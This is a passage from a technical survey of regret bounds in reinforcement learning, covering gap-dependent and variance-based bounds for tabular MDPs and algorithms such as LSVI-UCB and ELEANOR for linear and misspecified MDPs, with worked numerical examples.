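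An optimal action has zero gap, so the proof can't compare its surplus with its own gap and uses the shortfall of the whole policy instead. If a policy makes a mistake, its shortfall is at least Δmin times the probability of making that mistake. Subtracting Δmin/(2H) from every surplus at and after the mistake removes at most half of this shortfall. A factor of 2 in the bound makes up for this, so the proof can drop every surplus below Δmin/(2H).

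With a variance-based bonus, the surplus at a pair is about √(Var·L/N), which stays above gap/(4H) for the first 16H²·Var·L/gap² visits. Summing the surpluses over these visits, as in the UCBVI proof, gives at most 8H·Var·L/gap. Var is at most of order H², which gives the H³/gap in the bound.

The same proof also covers small K, because the bound for each group of pairs can be the smaller of the clipped sum and the usual unclipped sum. The regret bound therefore scales as √(H³SAK) when K is small and as ln K when K is large, and the algorithm does not need the gaps as input.

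### What optimism costs at optimal actions

The term Z·H³/Δmin can be much larger than the sum over the bad actions. Suppose there are 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and every state has one optimal action at each step. That gives 200 optimal and 800 bad combinations of state, action and step. If one bad combination has a gap of 0.01 and the others have a gap of 0.5, the sum of the inverse gaps is about 1,700, while Z/Δmin is 200/0.01 = 20,000. The one small gap accounts for more than 90% of the total because Z/Δmin applies it to all 200 optimal combinations.

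Simchowitz and Jamieson show that optimistic algorithms do incur part of this extra regret. They construct a problem with two steps and two actions in which one state has a gap of ε and all other gaps are at least 1/2. The inverse gaps add up to about S + 1/ε, but every optimistic algorithm known at the time had regret of order S/ε.

This happens because these algorithms keep a separate bonus for every state. Suppose an action is worse than the best one by a small amount ε and leads to one of S states at random, each with a noisy reward. After N tries each state has only N/S visits, so the average bonus there is about √(S/N). It drops below ε after S/ε² tries, which add S/ε to the regret. A learner that averaged the rewards following the action would need only 1/ε² tries. With 20 states and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 tries instead of 200,000.

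In 2021 Xu, Ma and Du published AMB, a Q-learning method designed to avoid this extra regret. It keeps upper and lower estimates and updates them over several steps at once. They also proved that if many states have more than one optimal action, every algorithm's regret must include a term of order Z′/Δmin, where Z′ counts the optimal actions in these states.

### States that a good policy never reaches

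Bounds based on ordinary gaps also include terms for choices that do not matter. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Marinov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light at a busy crossing. A crash is then inevitable, and steering makes it only slightly better or worse. The learner does not need to know how to steer during the crash, because it can quickly learn to stop at the light.

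In the formal version, the optimal action at the first decision ends with a reward of c + ε. The other action leads to a second decision, where the learner gets ε or 0. The gaps are c at the first decision and ε at the second. The earlier bound includes a 1/ε term, although the learner can stop taking the other action after about ln K/c² tries. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1/√K, the earlier bound grows like √K and the new one like ln K.

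Dann, Marinov and colleagues replace the gap with a return gap. For each state-action pair, they consider all policies that reach the pair and make at least one mistake, either on the way or at the pair itself. They take the smallest total gap that any of these policies accumulates up to and including the pair, and divide it by H. The return gap is the larger of this number and the ordinary gap. In a two-step version of the example with c = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the return gap at the second decision is about 0.25, and the pair's term in the regret bound falls from 1,000 to 4, ignoring logarithmic factors.

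If the learner can reach and use a pair only through optimal actions, the pair drops out of the sum. Apart from terms that do not depend on the gaps, the new bound is ln K times the sum of Var/(return gap) over the remaining pairs. It is never worse than the earlier bound, and it applies to the same algorithm, so the improvement comes entirely from the proof. It still has the factor S in problems like the one with S noisy states. Dann, Marinov and colleagues also prove that, even in deterministic problems, optimistic algorithms cannot reach the best possible regret unless the optimal policy is unique.

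### Gap bounds for Q-learning

For the Q-learning algorithm of Jin and colleagues with the simple bonus, Yang, Yang and Du proved a bound of order H⁶SA/Δmin·ln K in 2021. It charges every pair as if it had the smallest gap. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, proved the first bound for this algorithm that uses each pair's own gap. In a simplified form it is of order

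ln K · [ Σ H⁵/gapₕ(s,a) + Z·H⁵/Δmin ] + H³SA.

Gap-dependent analyses treat optimal and suboptimal state-action pairs separately because, over K episodes, the learner visits a suboptimal pair only about ln K times but can visit an optimal pair in every episode.

The full version of the bound uses the smallest gap at each step separately and multiplies only by the number of optimal actions at later steps. In the example with one gap of 0.01, if that gap is at the last step, the factor in front of ln K falls to about 1.8 × 10⁸, compared with 10¹⁰ for the 2021 bound, because no uncertain values come after it. If all gaps are equal, the two bounds are of the same order.

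Zhang, Zheng and Xue also found two errors in AMB. The algorithm truncates its estimates where the proof requires untruncated ones, and the proof applies a concentration inequality to terms that do not meet the inequality's conditions. They corrected both errors and proved a gap-dependent regret bound for the new version, which had lower regret than the original in their simulations.

### Low variance

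Some problems have small gaps but little randomness. EULER's regret bound depends on σ², the largest variance of the reward plus the optimal value at the next state, over all steps, states and actions. When converted to the setting where transitions differ between steps, the bound is of order σH√(SAK) + H⁴S²A. Its leading term is smaller than √(H³SAK) when σ² is below H. A second bound for EULER matches the worst-case rate, so high variance does not make the guarantee worse than that rate. EULER does not require σ as an input.

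To achieve this, EULER computes an upper and a lower estimate of every value. Its bonus uses the variance of the upper estimate, and the distance between the two estimates limits how wrong that variance can be. This distance matters most at next states that are likely according to the data, and it shrinks quickly there because the learner visits those states often.

In the machine example, running a good machine leads to a value of 1 or 0.4 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.09. No other action has a higher variance. Zanette and Brunskill work out three more general cases for time-homogeneous transitions.

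- In a deterministic problem σ is zero, and EULER's regret is of order SAH² up to logarithms. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps that is 10,000. A learner that knows the problem is deterministic needs to see each transition only once, so its regret is at most about SAH, or 1,000.
- If the next state does not depend on the current state or action, the optimal values of any two states differ by at most 1, because only the immediate reward can differ. Regret is then of order √(HSAK), compared with H√(SAK) in the worst case.
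- In a chain with N states and N steps, where the reward is at the far end, random exploration fails as it does in the combination lock, but the variance is low. EULER's leading term is therefore √(NAK) instead of √(N³AK), or 50 times smaller when N is 50.

Variance bounds also remain useful when gaps are small, because they do not change as a gap shrinks to zero, while gap bounds grow without limit.

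### Combining gaps and variance

The variance at the noisiest step can overstate the randomness of the whole episode, because the expected sum of the variances along a path is at most H². Later bounds use V, the largest expected total variance of any policy over an episode. The Cauchy–Schwarz step in the UCBVI proof then gives regret of order √(HSA·V·K).

Chen and colleagues proved a gap bound for MVP that uses the total variance as well. Their variance, Vc, is the largest expected total over an episode given that the learner visits a particular state at a particular step. If Vc is at most H², the bound is of order

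ln K · [ Σ Vc/gapₕ(s,a) + Z·Vc/Δmin + H⁴SA·max(S,H) ].

When Vc is larger, H² replaces it, with an extra ln K in the sum. This bound has H² where the 2019 bound had H³, and it is lower still when the problem has little randomness.

The derivation does not clip the terms for suboptimal actions. When a learner takes an action, the gap is at most the expected sum of the surpluses from that step onwards. Chen and colleagues add up this inequality over all visits, giving each pair a weight equal to its variance Var. Apart from smaller terms this gives

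Σ Var·gap·N ≤ Vc · R, with R = Σ √(Var·N·L),

where N is the number of visits to a pair, and R is also a bound on the regret. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, R² is at most Σ Var·gap·N times Σ L/gap. Hence R² ≤ Vc·R·Σ L/gap, and dividing by R leaves Vc·Σ L/gap.

Chen and colleagues also show that V cannot replace Vc. In their example, the learner walks along a corridor and at each step has a small chance of entering a side room, where it chooses between actions that give a reward of 10 or 0 with almost equal probability. With 10 steps and a 1 in 1,000 chance per step, the learner reaches the room in about 1% of episodes. The total variance V is only about 1 because visits are rare, but the variance given a visit is about 25.

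To detect a gap of 0.1 in the room, the learner needs about 2,500 visits to it at each step, which takes about 2.5 million episodes. It will eventually make these visits, and each bad action at each step then adds regret of about 25/0.1 times ln K. Rare states hardly affect a √K bound, but they matter in a ln K bound, which describes what happens when K is large enough for the learner to visit them many times. The lower bound matches the sum over suboptimal actions up to logarithms, but not the term with Δmin.

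### When the logarithmic bound takes over

Suppose all positive gaps are equal to Δ and the variances V and Vc are equal. The gap terms then add up to HSA·V·ln K/Δ, which is less than √(HSA·V·K) once

K > HSA·V·(ln K)²/Δ².

At that point the √K bound limits the average regret per episode to Δ/ln K, so a gap starts to help when the worst-case guarantee on average regret is already smaller than the gap.

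The table gives the number of episodes after which the logarithmic bound is lower, for 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and the largest possible variance, V = H² = 100. It omits constants and all logarithms except ln K. The last column includes the term H⁴SA·max(S,H)·ln K, which equals 20 million × ln K here.

| Gap Δ | Gap terms alone | Full bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | 3.4 trillion |
| 0.1 | 5 billion | 3.7 trillion |
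| 0.01 | 750 billion | 7.9 trillion |

A gap of 1 is large, since values here are at most 10. If we count only the gap terms, a gap of 1 helps 25,000 times sooner than a gap of 0.01. In the full bound the difference almost disappears, because the term that does not depend on the gaps outweighs the others at all three gap sizes. Simchowitz and Jamieson hoped in 2019 that later work would remove this term, but the 2025 bound for MVP still contains it.

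## Large state spaces with linear transitions

Every regret bound so far depends on the number of states S, and in many problems S is too large for the bound to be useful. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, about 10³⁰, and a text of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10⁴⁰⁰. With so many states, a learner has almost no repeat visits to count. For the images, with 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, HSA is about 6 × 10³¹. By the tabular lower bound, every learner has regret of order HK on some problems of this size until it has played about that many episodes.

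To learn efficiently in a large state space, the learner needs an assumption that links states, so that visiting one state-action pair also gives information about others. The simplest such assumption uses a known feature map φ, which turns each pair into a vector of d numbers, and takes rewards and transition probabilities to be linear in these numbers. The dimension d then replaces S and A in the regret bound.

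### Linear rewards and transitions

An MDP is linear if, at every step h,

rₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θₕ and Pₕ(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μₕ(s′),

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of the d entries. The learner knows φ but does not know the vector θₕ or the vectors μₕ(s′), of which there is one for every next state s′. By convention φ(s,a) has length at most 1, and θₕ and the sum of all μₕ(s′) have length at most √d. The entries of μₕ(s′) may be negative, as long as every product is a valid probability.

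The definition is easiest to picture when the entries of φ(s,a) are nonnegative and sum to 1. The next-state distribution for (s,a) is then a mixture of d unknown distributions, with weights φ(s,a).

Every tabular problem fits the definition with d = SA. The vector φ(s,a) has a 1 in the entry for (s,a) and zeros elsewhere, and the matching entries of θₕ and μₕ(s′) are the pair's reward and its probability of transition to s′. The machine example has four pairs but needs only three features, because servicing has the same reward and next-state probabilities whether the machine is good or worn.

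Linear transitions make planning linear too. For any function V of the next state,

PₕV(s,a) = Σ φ(s,a)·μₕ(s′)V(s′) = φ(s,a)·w, with w = Σ μₕ(s′)V(s′), summing over s′.

The vector w is the same for all states and actions, so its d entries determine the average next-step value of every state-action pair. In the machine example, the values at step 2 are 1 for a good machine and 0.4 for a worn one. This gives w = (0.7, 0.4, 0.94), with entries for running a good machine, running a worn one and servicing. Adding the rewards (1, 0.4, 0) gives the Q-values at step 1, which are 1.7, 0.8 and 0.94.

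The learner needs only the vector w for the value functions it plans with. Estimating μₕ itself would be infeasible, since it has d entries for each of perhaps 10³⁰ next states.

### Regression instead of counting

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB), the first algorithm for linear MDPs with polynomial regret and running time that does not need a simulator. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step and does the following at every step h.

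1. For each earlier episode i, compute a target yᵢ, the reward at step h plus the current estimate V̂ₕ₊₁ at the state that followed.
2. Find the vector w that minimises Σ (yᵢ − φᵢ·w)² + |w|², where φᵢ is the feature vector of the pair visited in episode i. This is ridge regression, and the term |w|² keeps the solution stable when there are few data.
3. Set Q̂ₕ(s,a) = min{H, φ(s,a)·w + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a))}, where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of all φᵢφᵢᵀ.

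The learner then plays the episode greedily. The factor β is of order dH.

The d × d matrix Λ measures how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space, and 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) acts as a visit count. In the tabular case it is exactly N + 1. In general, a visit to one state-action pair can also raise the count of others. Suppose d is 2 and the learner has made 100 visits to pairs with features (1, 0) and 100 to pairs with features (0, 1). A pair with features (0.5, 0.5) then has an effective count of 202, even if the learner has never visited it. The bonus is called elliptical because feature vectors with the same bonus form an ellipse.

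The regret proof again bounds regret by the sum of the bonuses. In the tabular case the sum of 1/N at one step was at most SA times a logarithm. A result from linear bandits, the elliptical potential lemma, bounds the sum of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ at one step by d times a logarithm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots add up to about √(dK) per step and H√(dK) over all steps. Multiplying by β = dH gives regret of order

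dH · H√(dK) = √(d³H⁴K).

With d = 20 and H = 10, this bound falls below the trivial limit HK after d³H² = 800,000 episodes, however many states there are. For a tabular problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, d is 100 and the bound is 316 times the optimal tabular rate. The running time is of order d²AHK² because the learner recomputes the targets of all past episodes before each new one.

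### Why the bonus contains the factor d

If V̂ₕ₊₁ were a fixed function, β could be of order H√d. Each target would be a linear function of the features plus noise. The noise would be the difference between the value at the next state and its expected value. It would have mean zero and be at most H in absolute value, so the standard error bound for linear bandits would apply.

However, as in UCBVI, the learner fits V̂ₕ₊₁ to data from the same episodes. If it reached a state s′ in episode i and then did unusually well by chance, V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) is higher as a result. The regression at step h uses V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) in its target, so the noise in that target need not have mean zero.

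An error bound that holds for every possible value function would multiply UCBVI's regret bound by √S, which is too much when the state space is large. But LSVI-UCB can only produce value functions of a particular form, each determined by a vector w with d entries and a matrix with d² entries. Jin and colleagues therefore use a covering argument. They take a finite list of functions such that every function of this form is very close to one on the list, and require the error bound to hold for the whole list at once.

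The size of the list is exponential in d², so its logarithm is of order d², which is 400 for d = 20. Replacing d with d² under the square root increases the error bound from H√d to dH. The regret bound is larger by the same factor of √d, at d^{3/2}H²√K instead of dH²√K.

### Reaching the optimal rate

The rate √(d³H⁴K) is a factor of √(dH) above the lower bound of d√(H³K). He, Zhao and colleagues (2023) close this gap with the LSVI-UCB++ algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*.

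The factor √H disappears because the regression takes variance into account. LSVI-UCB treats every target as equally noisy. LSVI-UCB++ estimates the variance σ² of the next-step value at each visit and divides that visit's squared error by σ², so predictable outcomes count for more. It obtains the variance from two further linear quantities, the average of V̂ and the average of V̂². After this weighting the noise has a variance of about 1, and β can be of order √d. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the bonuses by

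√d · √(Σσ²) · √(dH) = √d · √(H²K) · √(dH) = d√(H³K),

since the variances add up to about H²K over the run, as they do for UCBVI.

This calculation needs β without the extra √d from covering. He and colleagues split V̂ₕ₊₁ into the optimal value function V^⋆ₕ₊₁ and the excess V̂ₕ₊₁ − V^⋆ₕ₊₁, as the UCBVI proof does. Only the excess depends on the data and needs covering, and its variance eventually becomes small enough to offset the extra √d. To limit the excess, the algorithm also maintains a lower estimate of the optimal value function, as EULER does.

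The learner fixes the weight of a visit once while V̂ keeps changing, so the weight must remain valid in all later episodes. LSVI-UCB++ therefore takes the minimum of the new and previous upper estimates, as UCBVI does, and never lets the lower estimate fall. But a minimum of many functions is harder to cover than a single function. If the learner updated its estimates after every episode, the logarithm of the covering list's size would grow in proportion to K. It instead updates them only when the determinant of Λ at some step has doubled, which happens about dH times, up to a logarithmic factor. This also lowers the running time to order d⁴H³AK, which is linear in K.

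Hu and others gave an earlier proof of the same rate in 2022. It enforced the monotone estimates in a different way and contained an error, which they later fixed by adopting the rare updates.

The full bound is d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸. With d = 20 and H = 10, the leading term exceeds the second only after d¹²H¹³ episodes, about 4 × 10²⁸. The older LSVI-UCB has the better guarantee until about 2 × 10²⁶ episodes. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) shows that a √K rate is also possible in polynomial time when an adversary changes the losses between episodes.

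The lower bound comes from Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*. In their hard problem the learner walks along a chain of states. Each action is a list of d−1 signs, plus or minus. At every step the learner jumps with a probability of about 1/H to a goal state, which gives a reward of 1 at each remaining step. Every sign that agrees with a hidden list for that step raises this probability by Δ, and every other sign lowers it by Δ. With Δ of order 1/√(HK), the learner has too few episodes to identify the signs and gets a constant fraction of them wrong. It loses about dΔ in probability at each step, and a jump is worth about H, so the regret over K episodes is of order

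K · H · dΔ · H = d√(H³K).

This problem has 2^(d−1) actions, or 524,288 for d = 20, and problems with fewer actions can be easier. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (2026) proves that the optimal rate is d^(3/4)√K in one-step problems whose number of actions is polynomial in d. Tabular problems are also easier, since the linear rate with d = SA is √(SA) times the optimal tabular rate.

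### Mixtures of known models

The linear mixture MDP is a different model with a similar name. It assumes that

Pₕ(s′|s,a) = Σ θₕ,ᵢ Pᵢ(s′|s,a), summing over i = 1, …, d,

where the learner knows the d transition models Pᵢ and has to find the weights θₕ,ᵢ. Suppose a warehouse robot comes with simulators for dry, wet and icy floors, and the real floor behaves like an unknown blend of them. The learner then has three numbers to estimate at each step. In a linear MDP it has d unknown numbers for every next state. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on horizon-free regret for linear MDPs, call the linear MDP fundamentally harder for this reason.

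In a linear mixture MDP, each of the d known models predicts an average next-step value for any value function V, and the true average is the sum of these predictions weighted by θₕ. In value-targeted regression, the learner regresses the observed next-step values on the predictions. The same θₕ is correct for every V, so the learner can keep the value function it used in each past episode. That function depends only on the episodes before that one, so the noise has mean zero and the proof needs no covering argument. In a linear MDP, the vector w changes with V, so the learner has to recompute all past targets with its latest estimate.

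Zhou and colleagues add variance weights to this method and obtain regret of order d√(H³K) + √(dH⁴K) + d²H³ + d³H². If d is at least H, this matches the lower bound once K exceeds about d⁴H + d³H², which is 2.4 million episodes in the example. The drawback is that the learner must average V over all next states under each known model to form its predictions. This takes little computation only if the models have a convenient structure or an efficient routine exists for such averages. LSVI-UCB avoids this step because it evaluates V̂ only at states it has seen.

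### Logistic transitions

In both models, a linear formula has to produce valid probabilities, nonnegative and adding up to 1, for every state-action pair. Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs*, study a model that guarantees this by making Pₕ(s′|s,a) proportional to exp(φ(s′|s,a)·θₕ), where φ now describes a state, an action and a next state, and θₕ contains d unknown numbers.

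The best earlier regret bound for this model was dH²√K. Boudart and colleagues prove a bound of dH²σ̄√K, where σ̄² is an average variance divided by H². The variance is that of the optimal value at the next step, computed at each state the learner visits as if it took the optimal action there. σ̄² is at most 1/4, and it is small if the likely next states have similar values. Boudart and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order. In the hard instance for that lower bound, σ̄ is about 1/√H, which gives d√(H³K) again.

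LIVAROT, the algorithm of Boudart and colleagues, has two weaknesses. It plans by maximising a non-concave function over a confidence set, a problem they solve only approximately in their simulations. It also begins with an exploration phase whose length grows like κ⁸d⁶, where κ measures how small the transition probabilities can get. With two possible next states and θₕ of length at most 1, the general upper bound on κ is about 218, which gives a bound on κ⁸ of about 5 × 10¹⁸. Boudart and colleagues report that far shorter phases work in their simulations.

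| Model | What the learner knows | Unknown numbers per step | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | d features of each pair | d for every next state | d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ |
| Linear mixture MDP | d complete transition models | d | d√(H³K) + √(dH⁴K) + d²H³ + d³H² |
| Logistic MDP | d features of each pair and next state | d | dH²σ̄√K, plus the exploration phase |

### Long episodes and gaps between actions

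The refinements for tabular problems partly carry over to linear MDPs. If the total reward is at most 1 and the transitions are time-homogeneous, Zhang and colleagues prove regret of order d^5.5√K + d^6.5, with H only in the logarithms. Their proof bounds how much the optimal values can change over the episode by a polynomial in d, where the tabular proof used a polynomial in S. No computationally efficient implementation of the algorithm is known. With rewards of at most 1/H per step, the bound of He and colleagues becomes d√(HK) plus smaller terms. The leading term in Zhang and colleagues' bound is smaller than this only if H exceeds d⁹, which is about 5 × 10¹¹ for d = 20.

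Regret bounds also improve when the gaps between actions are large. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that LSVI-UCB has expected regret of order d³H⁵/Δmin up to logarithms, where Δmin is the smallest positive suboptimality gap. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, lower the bound to d²H³/Δmin + d⁶H⁵ for a slightly modified LSVI-UCB++.

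The proof considers each episode only from its first mistake onward, where a mistake is an action with a positive gap. Let L be the number of episodes with a mistake and X the total amount by which the learner overrates its policy at these first mistakes. The usual √K analysis, applied to these L episodes alone, gives X ≤ d√(H³L) + d⁶H⁵. An optimistic learner makes a mistake only if it overrates its policy by at least Δmin, so L is at most X/Δmin. Substituting this for L and solving for X gives the bound.

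The leading term is the best possible for algorithms that combine ridge regression with an elliptical bonus of this type. Zhang and colleagues show that every such algorithm has regret of order d²H³/Δmin on some linear MDP, once K is large enough. For arbitrary algorithms they prove a lower bound of order dH³ ln K/Δmin, so a factor of d remains open. With d = 20 and H = 10, though, the term d⁶H⁵ is 6.4 × 10¹², and the leading term is larger only if Δmin is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The bound also requires a positive Δmin over all states. If states vary continuously and the best action differs between regions, the gap usually shrinks to zero near the boundary between them, and the bound doesn't apply.

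### What features from a neural network would have to satisfy

A neural network that estimates Q-values computes a vector for each state-action pair in its last hidden layer and outputs a weighted sum of the vector's entries. This vector could serve as φ(s,a), but training would at best make the Q-values linear in it, and a linear MDP also needs linear transitions. In a linear MDP, two pairs with the same features must have the same reward and next-state distribution, and a pair whose features are the average of two others' must have the average of their next-state distributions.

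This is a severe restriction when transitions have little randomness. In a linear MDP, the table of transition probabilities at one step, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state, has rank at most d. In a deterministic environment each row contains a single 1, so the rank is the number of different next states that can be reached. A deterministic video game that can show a million different screens at some step therefore needs at least a million features, no matter how good the network is.

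The proof for LSVI-UCB needs PₕV to be linear in φ only for the value functions V that the algorithm can produce, which is somewhat weaker than the full definition. With suitable features, this may be a small class. For general features, there is little room to relax the assumption. Jin and colleagues consider finite state sets in which every state has two actions with different features. They prove that if one step of planning under every policy turns linear functions into linear functions, the transitions must be linear in φ.

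The features must also stay fixed while the learner collects data. A network that keeps training changes φ, and Λ is then built from features that the learner no longer uses. If a fixed φ fits only approximately, LSVI-UCB with a larger bonus still has a regret bound, but with an additional term linear in K.

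## When the linear model is wrong or only partly true

Features rarely satisfy the definition of a linear MDP exactly. They may fit the environment with a small error, or they may make the values of policies linear but not the transitions. Depending on which part of the assumption still holds, a learner may lose some reward in every episode, need a computation that has no known efficient algorithm, or need exponentially many episodes.

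### Linear up to an error

LSVI-UCB relies on one step of exact planning turning linear functions into linear functions. The inherent Bellman error ζ measures how far an environment departs from this. Applying one step of exact planning to a linear function φ(s,a)·w at step h+1 gives a function at step h, and ζ is the largest gap between that function and its closest linear approximation, over all state-action pairs, all steps, and all w that keep the values in range. It is zero in a linear MDP, and at most about 2κ if rewards and average next-step values are each linear up to an error of κ.

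Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, proved a regret bound for an algorithm called ELEANOR. With rewards in [0,1] it is of order

dH²√K + H√d·ζ·K.

The second term grows in proportion to K. With d = 100, H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, H√d·ζ is 1. Ignoring constants, the learner can therefore lose 1 unit of reward out of 10 in every episode, however long it learns, even though the model error is only 0.1% of the largest possible value. The first term, averaged over episodes, falls to the same level after 100 million episodes, and more data hardly improve the guarantee after that. The error term for LSVI-UCB has d in place of √d, so in this example the loss could be the whole reward.

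The factor H appears because the error recurs at every step. The factor √d comes from how regression spreads errors. Suppose the learner has visited d pairs whose features are the d coordinate directions, and the true value of each is ζ above the best linear function. Regression then raises each weight by ζ. For a new pair whose features all equal 1/√d, a vector of length 1, these errors add up to d·ζ/√d = √d·ζ. A visit to the new pair would correct the estimate, but there are many such directions. ELEANOR widens its confidence sets to allow for these errors, which requires ζ as an input.

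No other algorithm can avoid the factor √d in general. Suppose one of m actions in a one-step problem has a reward of Δ and the others have none. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, there are exp(γ²d/8) unit vectors in d dimensions whose pairwise dot products are at most γ in absolute value. Suppose each action has a different one of these vectors as its features, and w is Δ times the good action's vector. Then φ·w is Δ for the good action and at most γΔ in absolute value for the others, so the linear model has an error of at most ζ = γΔ. The features are the same whichever action is good, and trying a bad action rules out only that action, so the learner has to search one action at a time and loses Δ = ζ/γ per episode until it finds the good one.

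With d = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, there are about 268,000 such actions, and a model error of 0.01 hides a reward of 0.1. A smaller γ hides a larger reward but leaves fewer actions to search. Keeping the good action hidden for K episodes requires γ to be about √(8 ln K/d), so the loss per episode is √d·ζ up to a logarithmic factor. Zanette and colleagues add a sequence of such problems to a standard hard instance and obtain a lower bound with the same term H√d·ζ·K. At d = 100, the lemma's constants are too weak to force a loss of a full unit. The example above therefore shows what the guarantee allows, and an actual learner may do better.

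*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) bounds the regret of a learner that never explores, in problems where outside influences cause the randomness. The bound still includes a term proportional to K times the inherent Bellman error, which the paper calls unavoidable in general because even an oracle would incur it.

### Errors in places that matter less

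The inherent Bellman error gives full weight to a badly modelled state even if the learner almost never visits it. Suppose the features are off by 1 in a set of states that every policy reaches with probability at most 1%, and exact elsewhere. Then ζ is 1 and the bound above is useless, even though the average error over the states any policy visits is at most 0.01.

In *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Yang (2023) prove a regret bound of (√K + ζ̄K) times a polynomial in d and H, where ζ̄ is the model's average error over the states that a policy visits. The bound also covers some non-linear function classes. If the error is large in some states, the learner's estimates can't be optimistic everywhere. The proof therefore follows an imaginary run of the optimal policy to show that the estimates are nearly optimistic on average over the states that policy visits.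 One version of the algorithm does not need to know ζ̄. Agarwal and others showed in the same year that LSVI-UCB also tolerates errors of this kind.

The loss in every episode remains, but is now proportional to the average error. This loss can disappear if the model is most accurate for the best actions. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) assumes, for one-step problems, that the error at each action is at most a fraction ρ of that action's suboptimality gap. With ρ = 0.1, the error can be up to 0.05 for an action that is 0.5 worse than the best, but only 0.001 for an action that is 0.01 worse. As the learner plays better actions, the errors it encounters shrink, so the proof can bound their effect by a fraction of the regret itself. The fraction ρ has to be small when d is large. In the hidden-action problem, the error is at most γ times the gap, and for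 any fixed γ the search takes exponentially long in d.

### When every policy's value is linear

A weaker assumption requires only that Qₕ^π is linear in the features for every policy π, without requiring the transitions to be linear. Every linear MDP satisfies it, but the converse is false. Suppose a learner chooses between two corridors. One gives a reward of 1 at the entrance, the other gives a reward of 1 at the exit, and nothing the learner does inside changes the total. Both choices have value 1 under every policy, so they can have the same features. This is impossible in a linear MDP, where choices with the same features must have the same reward and next-state distribution.

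Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs*, show that the only obstacle to linear transitions is states like those inside the corridors, where the choice of action hardly matters. They define a state's range as the largest difference between the values of two actions there, under any policy. If every state's range is above some positive number, the transitions must be linear. A learner can therefore get a linear MDP by taking an arbitrary fixed action in low-range states, adding up the rewards along the way, and treating the stretch up to the next high-range state as one step.

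The learner does not know in advance which states to skip. SkippyEleanor guesses, plays, and checks whether the observed rewards agree with the guess. Each disagreement rules out part of the space of possible weight vectors, and this can happen only about d times per step, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the optimum after about H¹⁰d⁷/ε² episodes. This was the first polynomial bound under this assumption without a simulator, but with d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 1 it is about 10¹⁹ episodes. It is also a PAC guarantee, which by itself gives a regret bound no better than order K^(2/3). Weisz and colleagues know of no efficient way to run the algorithm.

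*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions, though rewards and starting states may still be random. It solves the problem of outdated data. A learner can estimate the value of its policy from the total reward it collects after a state-action pair, but once it changes its policy, the old totals describe a policy it no longer follows. A simulator would let it return to the same pair and try again, but without one it may never see the same state twice.

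Frozen Policy Iteration keeps only data that stays valid as its policy changes. It counts an action as covered if the elliptical bonus of its features is below a threshold, and it takes an uncovered action whenever the current state has one. After each episode it stores only the last uncovered state-action pair it visited, with the total reward that followed. In all later states of that episode, every action was covered. The algorithm freezes its choice in such a state by using only the data it had when all the state's actions first became covered. Because transitions are deterministic, the stored pair always leads to the same later states and the same frozen actions, so the stored total remains a valid sample.

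To get low regret, the algorithm runs this scheme at several accuracy levels at once. Its regret is of order dH³√K + √d·H²·κ·K, where κ is now the largest error in the linear fit to any policy's values. With d = 20, H = 10 and no error, the bound falls below HK after 4 million episodes. The error term is larger than ELEANOR's. With d = 100, H = 10 and κ = 0.01, it equals 10 per episode, which is the maximum reward.

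In tests on two standard balancing tasks, with five runs each, a simpler version of the algorithm did better with freezing than without. The proof does not extend to random transitions, where one path can stay within covered states while other possible paths leave them.

The values have to be linear for all policies. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) shows that if they are linear only for a given family of policies, finding a good policy is NP-hard.

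### Linear Bellman completeness

If the inherent Bellman error is zero, the environment satisfies linear Bellman completeness, meaning that the Bellman optimality backup of every linear function is also linear. Every linear MDP has this property. Neither this property nor the assumption that all policies have linear values implies the other.

Learning under completeness takes relatively few episodes. ELEANOR's regret is of order dH²√K, which for d = 20 and H = 10 falls below HK after 40,000 episodes. LSVI-UCB needs 800,000 episodes and a stronger assumption. Zanette and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for problems in which the reward from a single step can be as large as that from a whole episode. The unsolved problem is computation, because the usual exploration bonus no longer works.

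In a small example, the state at the last step is a number x between −1 and 1, and the only action has features (1, x) and a reward of (1+x)/2. One step earlier, action A leads to x = 0, and action B leads to x = 1 or x = −1 with equal probability. Both actions have features (1, 0). Any linear function c₀ + c₁x has an average of c₀ after either action, so completeness holds.

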